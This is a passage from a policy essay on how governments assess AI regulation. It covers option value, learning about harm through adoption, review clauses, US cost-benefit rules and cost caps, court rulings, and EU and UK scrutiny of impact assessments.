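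They also propose more robust qualitative reasoning, which should be easier to achieve. The UK department could have started by defining "Medium" harm reduction and saying what evidence would change the rating to "Low" or "High".

If the government treated the chatbot rule as an investment with real options, as Gibson and Tang advise, it could delay the rule until the study is ready, expand it from age checks to limits on design, revise checks that teenagers easily evade, or abandon it if the chatbots prove harmless. The government would have to monitor both the rule and the technology continuously and be willing to reopen decisions. If firms can't recover their costs, acting early out of caution reduces this flexibility, and the government has to decide whether it values caution or flexibility more.

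### Delaying rules while preparing to make them

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI bills yet. He reasons that a new rule should be judged partly by the flexibility it takes away. He thinks people would still be protected during the wait, because authorities can already use consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

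In the formula's terms, Rinehart thinks K is large and H is small. This is more plausible for some harms than others. US law already forbids discrimination in hiring, though the victims of biased software seldom find out. For existential risks, Rinehart considers detection more important than prevention, but detection helps only if the warning comes early enough to stop the catastrophe. He also acknowledges that waiting leaves companies uncertain about which rules they will face.

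Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree that governments should avoid overregulating for now, partly because rules are hard to change once adopted. But they want governments to start preparing now by hiring experts, arranging secure testing, obtaining information from developers and creating flexible legal powers. These preparations take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may be unable to regulate when it needs to. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly proposes that any narrow UK bill on AI safety aim to build regulatory capacity.

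An assessment could put a value on such preparation. If it raised the chance that the government would act on bad news about chatbots from 40% to 90%, the value of waiting would rise from £20 million to £45 million, so the preparation would be worth up to £25 million. Winter and Bullock go much further and argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on keeping options open. They say even a 5% chance of some positive effect on the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost. This can't be true of every measure, because a 5% chance of a very small improvement may be worth less than the measure costs.

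### Learning about harm by using AI

Rinehart wants to delay rules, but a government could also delay the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that this depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover harms only by using the technology, they learn nothing about those harms by delaying it.

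In Gans's model, an AI system brings a benefit b in each of two periods and may also do damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that it is harmful is µ. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the market that adopts it. Take a benefit of £100 million a year, possible damage of £350 million a year and a 30% chance of harm (invented figures, again without discounting). The expected result is a loss of £5 million a year, so without learning nobody should adopt the system. But if everyone adopts it, the government finds out within a year whether it is harmful, and can withdraw it if so:

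−£5m + (70% × £100m) = £65 million

Full adoption is worthwhile in this model as long as:

µ ≤ (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)

The discount factor, δ, is slightly below 1 if people care almost as much about the second period as the first. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the expected values in the proof give a plus.) At δ = 1, the highest allowable chance of harm in the example is 44%, compared with 29% without learning.

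If nobody can withdraw the system after adopting it, full adoption loses £10 million over the two years. Adoption by half the market still gains about £11 million, because the government might discover the harm before the other half adopts the system. The table gives Gans's first-period results, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything. In it, an optimist is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

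| How people learn about harm | AI can be withdrawn | AI can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| From laboratory tests, or as time passes | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

The case for speed therefore holds only if use reveals the harm, the government responds, and the damage done before then is bearable. Hiring software may fail the first condition, since even a million rejections reveal little if nobody compares applicants' results. A catastrophe fails the last one. If the possible damage were £1 trillion instead of £350 million, the highest acceptable chance of harm would fall from 44% to 0.02%. Gans mainly considered more familiar harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he accepts that AI's unintended consequences will probably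 be hard to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where adoption can't be reversed. It recommends a cap on how fast a technology can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives from use or with time. In their model, the cap gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what firms have learned privately or how much they care about harm to others, and the regulator has no reason to abandon the policy later. But to set the cap, the regulator needs to know how society values the technology's benefits and harms, so the method doesn't avoid the problem of unpriced harm.

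### What a review clause needs

All these proposals rely on a government that looks for harm and acts on what it finds. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review as a default for new technologies, but a promise to review a rule can mean very little. A useful assessment would specify:

- indicators that show how much harm is occurring;
- a date by which someone must review them;
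- a trigger, meaning a result that leads to a stricter or looser rule;
- the legal powers to make that change.

For a rule on testing hiring software, a regulator might audit 200 products a year and report after 18 months. It could extend the rule to more employers if over 10% of the products had an unexplained gap between men and women, and end the rule if fewer than 1% did. These numbers are illustrative. Setting the thresholds in advance makes it harder for ministers to explain away an unwelcome result.

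Governments may fail to repeal a needless rule or to adopt a necessary one. If the government in the chatbot example had only a 50% chance of repealing the cheaply reversible rule after a reassuring study, regulating now would be worth £42.5 million instead of £65 million, which is less than waiting would be worth. A sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, makes repeal more likely, but a useful rule may also expire because lawmakers are busy with something else.

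Cave and Gibson explain that UK law requires new regulations to include a review clause, unless the minister publishes a statement that a review isn't appropriate. Gibson counted 40 overdue reviews in November 2026, which suggests that setting a date is not enough to ensure that reviews happen on time.

The table compares the EU and UK plans for AI with the list above. The EU column combines the Commission's 2021 monitoring plan with the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

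| Requirement | EU | UK, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights | Share of people harmed by AI, with no data yet |
| Review date | Yearly for the lists of banned and high-risk uses; whole Act by August 2029 | No statutory review, because the principles are voluntary |
| Trigger | For a new high-risk use, a risk at least as great as that of uses already listed | Better understanding of the risks |
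| Powers | Commission can add or remove high-risk uses; new bans need legislation | Regulators' existing powers; new ones need legislation |

The EU comes much closer to meeting the requirements. Its trigger still depends on judgement, because no set number of incidents obliges the Commission to act. Its indicators also depend on what companies report. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the scope of this duty as legally uncertain. If developers interpret the duty narrowly, a low count could mean either that the models are safe or that nobody has reported the harm.

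The UK has put more effort into learning than into powers to act. It set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks but had not regulated the development of the most advanced models by July 2025, when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed its approach. If the institute found a serious danger that existing regulators had no power to address, ministers would need Parliament to pass a bill before they could act. The value of waiting therefore depends partly on how quickly Parliament could do so, which the 2023 assessment did not estimate.

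## US federal rules: unpriced benefits, cost caps and the courts

A US agency may adopt a rule whose main benefit has no price. Since January 2025, however, it has generally had to offset the rule's full cost by repealing other rules, and the rule's benefits, priced or unpriced, do not reduce the amount it must offset.

### Which rules need a full analysis

Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993 and still in force, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of every "significant" rule they send to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*. For the largest rules, agencies must do a full analysis that compares the rule with alternatives and quantifies costs and benefits wherever the agency can. In listings from June 2026, OIRA put a rule in this group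 if it would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year or materially harm such things as jobs, competition or public safety. President Biden had raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but the Trump administration restored the $100 million figure.

Benefits as well as costs can count toward the $100 million threshold, whereas the UK threshold measures only the burden on firms. But effects without a price don't count. A ban on software that reads workers' faces might cost firms $20 million a year (an invented figure) and spare millions of workers an indignity, yet fall below the threshold. OIRA's staff could still review it, because they can call in smaller rules that raise novel legal or policy issues. Graham and Noe (2026), who both held senior posts at OIRA under George W. Bush, recount in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* that Biden reserved this power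 for the head of OIRA. They don't expect a later president to do the same. They also note that President Trump extended OIRA's review to independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and could write rules for AI products.

Agencies can count unquantified benefits because of the wording of President Clinton's 1993 order. It told them to adopt a rule only after a "reasoned determination" that its benefits "justify" its costs, and it recognised that some of both are hard to quantify. *Executive Order 12866*, a legal commentary written when the order was new, contrasts this with President Reagan's 1981 order, which required benefits to "outweigh" costs. Suppose a rule costs $200 million, brings $120 million in priced benefits and also protects people's dignity. Officials applying "outweigh" might simply subtract one sum from the other,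 but under "justify" they can conclude that the dignity is worth the remaining $80 million, if they give reasons.

The change was partly in emphasis, since Reagan's order also told agencies to describe benefits they could not express in money. President Obama's 2011 order stated that agencies "may" consider equity, human dignity and fairness, and discuss them in words. The Center for Progressive Reform complained that "may" also lets agencies leave these values out. Trump amended Clinton's order in February 2025 but kept the word "justify", as The Regulatory Group's *EO12866 amended by EO14215* shows.

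### Two editions of Circular A-4

In April 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed replacing the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, to reflect what economists and other scientists had learned in 20 years (Hay and Xie, 2023, *Circular A-4*). The two editions differ less on unquantified effects than the political dispute over them might suggest. Both warn against relying on monetised net benefits alone and call on agencies to explain why an unpriced effect matters.

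Under the 2003 edition, agencies *should* do a breakeven analysis if unpriced effects are likely to be important, while in 2023 the Office of Management and Budget wrote only that they *may* consider one. The 2023 edition was more helpful on dignity, suggesting that agencies ask the people a rule would affect to draw on their own experience in describing how it might enhance or diminish their dignity. An agency writing a rule on face-reading software could have interviewed workers who sit in front of the cameras. The 2003 edition doesn't forbid such interviews, but an agency short of time is less likely to hold them without a prompt.

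Eight outside experts reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB. One of them later judged that the 2003 edition still gave useful guidance but could have covered more. Another economist, Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, had urged OMB to make the draft consistent with Circular A-94, the equivalent guidance for federal spending. OMB did so, then withdrew the new A-4 but left the new A-94 in place, at least at first. Safety programmes paid for by the government therefore came under different guidance from safety rules paid for by firms.

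According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 edition applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, and OMB withdrew it a month later. As of December 2026, agencies still have to follow the 2003 edition.

Later memoranda changed how agencies use it. In October 2025, OIRA issued *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a memorandum on repealing rules. Agencies may now count the private freedom that a repeal restores, in words if they can't find a number. OIRA also described when an analysis can omit numbers altogether, giving the example of a rule on using the American flag on wine labels, which would affect only "dignatarian interests". But it warned agencies not to rely on words alone where numbers are possible.

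This is a sensible account of when to quantify, and although OIRA wrote it for repeals, the reasoning applies equally to new rules. If an agency may assess respect for the flag without pricing it, it may do the same for a worker's interest in not having their moods inferred from camera footage. An agency that described the freedom an employer gains from a repeal, but not the dignity workers lose, would be counting unpriced effects on one side only. Farber (2026) argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies under Trump overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

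The memorandum also shortened OIRA's review of repeals from the usual 90 days to 28, or 14 if the agency considers the rule plainly unlawful. OIRA wants agencies to repeal unlawful rules without first inviting public comments, so the public would have no chance to point out harms the agency had missed until after the repeal took effect. OIRA urges agencies to add a cost-benefit analysis as a further defence in court, but regards the legal argument as enough.

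In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, argues that OIRA's guidance formally instructs officials to ignore analysis that weighs against a repeal. He slightly overstates this, since OIRA also told agencies to quantify where they can. His point about time is stronger, because 28 days is not long to check a claim that a safeguard never did any good.

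### What a cost cap counts

A regulatory cost cap limits the total cost of new rules without counting their benefits. Trump imposed one on 31 January 2025 in Executive Order 14192, which requires agencies to repeal at least ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's cost. Clark (2025), as OIRA's acting head, set out the details in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*. If ten repeals save $200 million and a new rule costs $150 million, the agency has met both requirements and can bank the other $50 million for a later rule. From fiscal year 2026, OMB also gives each agency a yearly limit on the total net cost of its rulemaking.

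Suppose an agency requires employers to test hiring software for bias, at a cost of $30 million a year (an invented figure). Under OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, agencies normally treat a yearly cost as permanent and discount it at 7%:

$30 million ÷ 0.07 = about $429 million

(This example leaves out OIRA's conversion of every figure to its value in 2024.) The agency must therefore complete ten repeals that together save at least $429 million. If it later repeals the testing rule, the entries change sign.

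| Effect | Adopting the testing rule | Repealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to employers | $429 million to offset | Up to $429 million in credit |
| Number of rules | Ten repeals needed | Counts as one repeal |
| Wrongful rejections | Reduction not counted | Increase not counted |
| Insult to applicants | Reduction not counted | Increase not counted |

Better methods of pricing harm would not change this table. Even if the agency proved that the tests prevented $1 billion of harm a year, it would still need the same ten repeals. Clark ruled out one way of bringing benefits back into the calculation. If an agency has always counted lower medical bills as a benefit of a safety rule, it may not subtract the higher medical bills after repeal from the credit it earns by repealing that rule.

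Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to weigh benefits when repealing rules as well as issuing them, so the agency must still consider the extra wrongful rejections when it decides whether to end the tests. The cap gives it a reason to favor repeal, because the savings would help offset the cost of another rule.

Assuming that costs last forever overstates the cost of temporary rules. If the testing rule expired after five years, it would cost about $123 million instead of $429 million. An agency may use a shorter period if it gives a specific and credible reason, and a sunset clause should qualify. The lower cost gives agencies a financial motive to adopt AI rules for a trial period.

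The accounting also favours rules that permit something new. If an agency lifts a ban on an AI product, Clark lets it claim the value of the lost opportunity, roughly what makers and buyers gain from the sales. The agency does not count any harm the product does to other people. The UK assessment treated its proposed bans in much the same way.

### The case for capping costs

When rules are assessed separately, an agency can justify each one and still impose an unreasonable total cost on firms. Nobody votes on that total the way Congress votes on government spending. Trump's order, in the Federal Register (2025), describes the cap as a budgeting process to control those costs. Crews (2023), in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, wanted to go further and replace the comparison of costs and benefits with cost budgets, partly because he thought the existing system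 was biased towards regulation.

Unpriced benefits strengthen the argument for a cost cap in one respect. An official who may appeal to dignity without measuring it can justify almost any cost, and a cap makes that official choose which rules matter most. A cap also forces agencies to review old rules, which they otherwise have little reason to do. If the ten rules they repeal were useless, firms save money and nobody loses protection.

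Supporters can point to large reported savings. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* counted 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new regulatory actions, with savings of $211.8 billion. Owens (2026), in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, credits the cap with making agencies more disciplined. For fiscal year 2026, OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* projected savings of $1.5 trillion. Partway through the year, American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) had counted $1.1 trillion in savings from 38 deregulatory rules and $41.8 billion in costs from six new regulatory rules.

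The 2025 savings look less impressive in detail. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that 428 of the 646 actions withdrew guidance, letters and internal documents rather than changing the Code of Federal Regulations. The Treasury claimed 61% of the savings without repealing any regulations, mostly by declaring old tax guidance obsolete. Agencies could also count small repeals towards the ratio but did not have to count new rules unless they were significant.

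The Department of Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion in savings from 32 actions, one of which formally ended anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants. Congress had let the legal authority for those standards lapse in July 2023, so the GW Regulatory Studies Center asked what burden was left to remove. The repeal removed no active protection either, but the department would have earned credit in the same way if the standards had still been keeping explosives from terrorists.

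These surpluses make the cap less of an obstacle to new rules, because banked savings don't expire. A new AI rule costing $429 million would use less than 1% of the Department of Homeland Security's savings for 2025, and its 32 repeals would cover three new rules. For an agency with savings that large, the number of repeals matters more than the money, and it could probably fit an AI safeguard under the cap if the White House wanted one. An agency with few old rules to repeal would have to ask OMB for another agency's surplus.

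### Exemptions that might cover AI rules

The order exempts rules on national security, but Clark defined such rules narrowly. The agency's analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's main direct benefit. If the rule is legally binding in its own right, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip the usual public consultation.

A rule that made AI developers protect their models' weights from foreign spies would probably meet the first condition. It would meet the second only in a case such as an imminent theft, where waiting for public comments would leave the weights exposed. A permanent testing regime that an agency had discussed with developers for a year would be unlikely to qualify. This is odd, because consultation is how the agency would learn whether the tests work.

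Other exemptions give agencies less relief. In an emergency, or when a statute or court sets a deadline, an agency can usually adopt the rule first and find the offsets later. OIRA may also exempt rules with trivial costs, and Clark's example is $50,000 in total. The American Action Forum found two health rules for which agencies claimed a further exemption because the rules would save the government a substantial amount of money. A bias test for private employers fits none of these categories unless Congress sets a deadline for it, and the agency would then still have to make the ten repeals.

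### How judges treat a missing number

President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 creates no rights that a court can enforce, so nobody can sue an agency for breaking it. Challengers rely instead on the statute behind the rule and on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges have no fixed test for unpriced benefits, but agencies can get a fair idea of what is allowed from the leading cases.

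*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) is the Supreme Court's main ruling on cost. The Environmental Protection Agency had found it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, and had refused to consider cost at that stage. It later estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The priced benefits of cutting the toxic emissions themselves were at most $6 million a year, although other benefits, mainly from cleaner air, were far larger. The Court ruled five to four that an agency can't call a rule "appropriate" without giving some attention to cost. The majority added that no rule is appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good.

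In *Michigan*, the Court did not require the agency to put a money value on every advantage and disadvantage. An agency regulating AI could therefore comply by stating the cost of its rule, describing the unpriced harm and explaining why preventing that harm is worth the cost. It would lose if it dismissed cost as irrelevant because safety was so important, unless its statute required it to disregard cost.

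In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), a federal appeals court faulted the Securities and Exchange Commission's analysis of a rule requiring companies to disclose more about buying back their own shares. The SEC had written that it could not quantify most of the rule's effects, although business groups had suggested ways to do so. The judges ruled that the SEC had neither answered these groups properly nor shown that the rule would bring real benefits. They cancelled the rule when the SEC failed to repair the analysis within 30 days. Labelling an effect "not quantifiable", as the European Commission does, would be risky in such a court if a critic had already proposed a way to quantify it.

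An agency can also lose in court by counting an unpriced benefit as zero. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the US road safety agency had set fuel economy standards for light trucks without giving any value to lower carbon emissions, because published estimates varied so widely. The judges said the value was "certainly not zero" and objected that the agency had priced other uncertain effects, such as congestion and noise. The UK's AI assessment had the same inconsistency in its treatment of trust and discrimination. But the American judges could cite a body of research on the cost of carbon, and a court that wanted to reject a blank entry for AI discrimination would have much less to cite.

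A 2014 case gives agencies more room to issue rules whose benefits they cannot quantify. Congress had told the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies report whether their minerals had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The commission could not estimate how much the reports would contribute to peace, and manufacturers sued. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the judges struck down part of the rule for violating free speech but rejected the argument that the commission had to quantify the benefits. Even if it had estimated how many lives the rule would save, they wrote, comparing lives with dollars would be like comparing apples with bricks. The commission's case was helped by Congress's earlier decision that the reports were worth having.

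Unpriced effects can also count against a rule. In 2023 an appeals court struck down a requirement for charter fishing boats to carry satellite trackers. According to Graham and Noe, the judges in *Mexican Gulf Fishing* found that the rule's small benefits bore no rational relationship to its serious costs, which included lost privacy. A rule that made AI companies store and search users' conversations for signs of terrorism would face the same objection, and its defenders would have to weigh the unpriced benefit of preventing attacks against the unpriced loss of privacy.

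### Could this process stop a rule on frontier AI?

Suppose an agency wanted to require developers' most capable models, known as frontier models, to pass safety tests before release. A conventional cost-benefit analysis would favor the rule's opponents, because they could estimate the cost of the tests and the delay, while the agency would have no agreed probability for the catastrophe it hoped to prevent.

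Graham and Noe expect courts to become more demanding. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a word such as "appropriate" requires, and Graham and Noe think they will increasingly take it to require that benefits exceed costs. In 2026 a Texas court cancelled a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger filings that had tripled firms' costs, partly because the commission had not adequately shown that the benefits were in reasonable proportion to the costs. Graham and Noe have spent years promoting cost-benefit analysis in government and would welcome this trend. Most of their recent examples come from courts in Texas and the appeals court above them, and judges elsewhere may not follow.

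The analysis alone seems unlikely to stop the rule. Agencies regularly adopt major rules without quantifying either costs or benefits, and an agency that published a breakeven threshold, with reasons for expecting to meet it, could defend its rule much better than one that gave no figure. Shapiro adds that presidents have almost always followed their own preferences when these conflicted with the analysis. A president who wanted the tests could probably get them past OIRA, and one who opposed them could block them whatever the cost-benefit ratio.

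The process is more likely to make the rule slower, narrower and easier to attack. The agency might spend a year or more on the analysis while the models improved. It might also drop whichever requirement was hardest to defend in numbers, even if it prevented the most harm. Congress could then cancel the finished rule under the Congressional Review Act, which gives cost-benefit analysis no formal role. President Trump had signed 22 such cancellations in his second term by 4 February 2026, according to Graham and Noe. Even with better evidence, a future government could not reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form without a new law.

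The journalism site Transformer reported in December 2026 that three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. None is law. Executive Order 12866 and the cost cap already cover that department, so even if the final text did not mention cost-benefit analysis, the regulator's major rules would need a full analysis and offsets unless Congress or the president exempted them. A decision about a single model, such as refusing to approve it, would normally be an order rather than a rule and so would need no impact assessment.

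The wording of such a law would matter more than any instruction to do an analysis. If Congress told the regulator to adopt "necessary and appropriate" safeguards, opponents could argue from *Michigan* and *Mexican Gulf Fishing* that each safeguard must be worth its cost. If Congress named the tests it wanted and set a date, judges would have less reason to ask whether the tests were worthwhile, much as in the case about minerals. Congress could also forbid the regulator to consider cost, as it has for some air quality standards. Under Clark's guidance, the regulator would then ignore cost when setting the standard, but would generally still have to find ten other rules to repeal.

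## What official reviewers demand of an assessment

The official reviewers of the main EU and UK assessments on AI and online safety asked mostly about costs, options and whether the government had shown there was a problem to solve. They did not object to blank entries for harm. American judges, by contrast, have sometimes faulted agencies for giving an unpriced benefit no value.

### Two opinions on the AI Act

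Commission staff sent a draft of the AI Act assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board in November 2020, and the Board gave it a negative opinion after a meeting on 16 December. The Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021) contains this opinion and the one that followed. The Board gave three main reasons for rejecting the draft. The draft did not explain how the Act would fit with planned rules on liability for damage done by AI. It described the options mainly by their legal form, without saying enough about what each would require. It also left unclear whether fixed compliance costs, which weigh most on firms with few sales, would keep small companies out of the market.

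The Board also asked about harm, but it didn't ask for numbers. It wanted a "firm justification" for banning the four practices the Commission planned to prohibit, and reasons for the list of high-risk systems and the list of obligations. It also asked how anyone could reliably identify a high risk when AI systems are complex, unpredictable and constantly changing. The Commission can't answer these questions with compliance costs. To justify a ban on social scoring, for example, it has to explain what is wrong with the practice.

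Another request was for indicators that would show whether the Act had worked. The final assessment included a plan to count serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, so on this point the review may have led to better data on harm. But the Board did not ask how many breaches the Act would prevent, at least in public. (It sent some technical comments to the Commission's staff privately.)

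The staff resubmitted the assessment in February 2021. This time the Board approved it without another meeting, asking only for the sources of the cost figures and an explanation of where and why they differed from those in the consultants' study. In a table attached to the opinion, the Commission called the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights "not quantifiable". The Board wrote only that it "notes" the estimated costs and benefits.

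The Board's request about costs was useful. The published assessment shows how the Commission got from hours of work to a total in euros, so critics could see that it had left out the two most expensive requirements. Nobody could check the benefits in the same way, because the assessment contained no calculation of them. The Board could have asked for a breakeven point, or for evidence that human oversight leads to fewer wrongful decisions, without requiring the Commission to put a price on a right.

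### Benefits to firms and benefits to victims

In April 2022 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed a draft assessment of rules to help people claim compensation for damage caused by AI. Its verdict, given in *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was "positive with reservations", so the staff had to revise the draft before consulting the European Commission's other departments.

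Here the Board did challenge an unpriced benefit. The draft claimed that businesses would gain more from clearer, more uniform law than they would pay in quantified costs. The Board asked for better grounds, partly because businesses seemed to disagree. Asking the people who are supposed to benefit is a sensible way to test a benefit without a price. The Commission could have tested the AI Act's promised benefits in the same way, by asking job applicants and benefit claimants.

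The table attached to the opinion puts the gain to businesses at between about €500 million and €1.1 billion. To get this range, the Commission assumed that the new rules would add 5% to the value of the part of the AI market that legal uncertainty would affect. The 5% came from a study of somewhat different measures, and the Board wanted the Commission to be open about that.

For victims, the same table lists an estimated saving of about €2,000 in legal costs per case, but no estimate of how much more compensation they would receive. The Commission explained that most of the products in question were not yet on the market, so there were no statistics on the damage they caused or on how often claims succeeded. The Board did not comment on this gap.

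Yet the accompanying table of costs contains a rough estimate of that extra compensation. The Commission expected liability insurance premiums to rise by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year, because insurers would have to compensate people who would otherwise have failed to prove their case. Apart from the insurers' expenses and profit, that money would go to victims. The estimate is weak, since it assumes a 15% rise in the share of premiums that covers AI. But the Commission relied on that assumption to estimate costs, so the Board could have asked why it did not also use it to estimate benefits.

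Two of the Board's other comments show how a reviewer can test an assessment without using prices. The Board noticed that two of the three options contained the same measures. One option added a later review, but the government could review the other as well. The Board therefore told the Commission to give both options the same scores for effectiveness, efficiency and coherence. The AI Act assessment would have benefited from a similar check of the preferred option's score for rights.

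The Board also wanted the baseline to reflect the damage that the AI Act would already prevent. That is correct in principle, since liability rules matter less if there are fewer accidents. But a year earlier, the Board had accepted that nobody could quantify the Act's effect on safety, so the earlier assessment contained no figure to use in the new baseline.

### What "fit for purpose" meant in 2024

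In the UK, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) rated the assessment of the Online Safety Act "fit for purpose" in September 2024. The rating depended only on the estimate of the law's net direct cost to business, £263 million a year, and the analysis of its effects on small firms. The assessment could therefore have passed without any evidence that the law would make people safer.

The RPC graded the rest of the analysis separately, on a scale from "good" to "very weak", and these grades did not affect the rating. It called the cost-benefit analysis "satisfactory" and considered breakeven analysis a reasonable choice, given how hard the benefits were to price. The department had admitted there was little evidence that harm would fall enough to cover the costs. The RPC suggested that the department discuss whether businesses thought the measures would work. Platforms know their own systems,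 but they also pay for the safeguards, so it would have been better to ask police and children's charities too.

The committee gave more space to the risk that the law itself might cause harm by leading platforms that face huge fines to delete lawful posts to be safe. It wanted the department to look at Germany's experience with a similar law. It also returned several times to AI-generated content. It doubted that keyword filters would keep up with sophisticated tools, and asked whether the department had allowed for enough trained moderators.

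A month later, the committee gave the same rating to the assessment of a bill that mostly loosens rules. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) accepts an estimate that the bill would save businesses £208.5 million a year. About £189 million of this would come from a register of underground assets such as pipes and cables, which has nothing to do with personal data. The committee thought the department should say more about the trade-off between lighter requirements on business and people's privacy, but this did not affect the rating either.

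The narrow rating left out unpriced effects in both directions. This made it easier to pass both a law that added safeguards and one that removed some, so the rating did not favour deregulation as such.

The data bill also shows an unpriced concern apparently outweighing a priced saving. An earlier version would have saved firms more on data protection, partly by changing when they had to answer people's requests to see their own data. The department dropped some of those measures, citing "implicit costs and policy risks". The committee asked what those costs and risks were. If the answer was a loss of privacy, the department had decided that avoiding it was worth more than a known sum of money, and readers could have learned from its reasoning.

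### A wider rating since then

In 2012 the government, which was trying to offset the cost of each new rule, limited the Regulatory Policy Committee's rating of impact assessments to the evidence on direct impacts on business. Departments seem to have neglected some of the areas the rating left out. In February 2023 the committee reported that 63% of assessments were weak or very weak in at least one area outside the rating. In 2024 it asked for the power to rate the whole analysis, because wider effects can matter far more than the cost to business.

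By then the government had agreed to a partial change, which it phased in by September 2024. The table compares the two systems, and its description of the current one comes from the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinions and ratings explained* (2025).

| Part of the assessment | Earlier system (used for both laws above) | Current system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost to business | Decides the rating | Separate grade, within a scorecard of impacts |
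| Effects on small firms | Decides the rating | Decides the rating, as part of the options |
| Reasons for acting, and range of options | Separate grade | Decides the rating |
| Case for the preferred option | Not listed separately | Decides the rating |
| Other costs and benefits, including harm prevented | Separate grade | Separate grade, within the scorecard |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Separate grade | Separate grade |

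An impact assessment can now get a red rating if the department has not shown that a problem exists. In its advice on avoiding that rating, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) tells departments to "show us the data" on the problem. It also expects robust figures for costs and benefits when a rule is significant. For an AI rule, data on the problem should mean evidence of how often the harm occurs.

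An assessment can still satisfy reviewers if it leaves some effects unpriced. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Duty to inform workers of right to join a union* gives the case for the preferred option a green rating, although none of the benefits has a money value. The committee was satisfied because the department had estimated the costs, described the benefits clearly and admitted what it could not price. An assessment of an AI rule to protect workers' dignity could presumably pass in the same way.

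The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) gives figures for 122 assessments under the new system. Of these, 70% were rated green when departments first submitted them, and 95% were green in the end. Most of those that were not green at first improved after a private warning. The concerns were mainly about the reasons for acting and the choice of options.

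The scorecards, where prevented harm would appear, did less well. The committee rated 20% of them, or about 24, weak or very weak, which it defines as "inadequate support for decision making". Only six assessments ended up with a red rating, so at least 18 must have passed with a scorecard the committee considered inadequate. The committee did not publish how many scorecards were weak on benefits rather than costs.

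### Assessments that reviewers need not see

The 2023 assessment of the UK's AI plans did not require the committee's scrutiny. Since 2018, departments had been allowed to publish an assessment with a consultation without sending it to the committee, although many sent theirs anyway.

The department's preferred plan might escape review even today. The government's guidance *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee* covers legal requirements on businesses, but the plan would have placed a duty on regulators. The regulators would then have issued their own rules or advice on AI, and the committee complained in 2024 that rules made by regulators were outside its remit. If the UK continues to leave AI to existing regulators, official reviewers may never examine much of what firms have to do.

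A bad review also has different consequences in the EU and the UK. A negative opinion from the Scrutiny Board sent the AI Act assessment back for a little over two months of work. In the UK, a red rating doesn't stop a bill, and the committee has sometimes received assessments when the legislation was already before Parliament. It has asked that ministers at least have to justify going ahead.

### Whether reviewers favour costs

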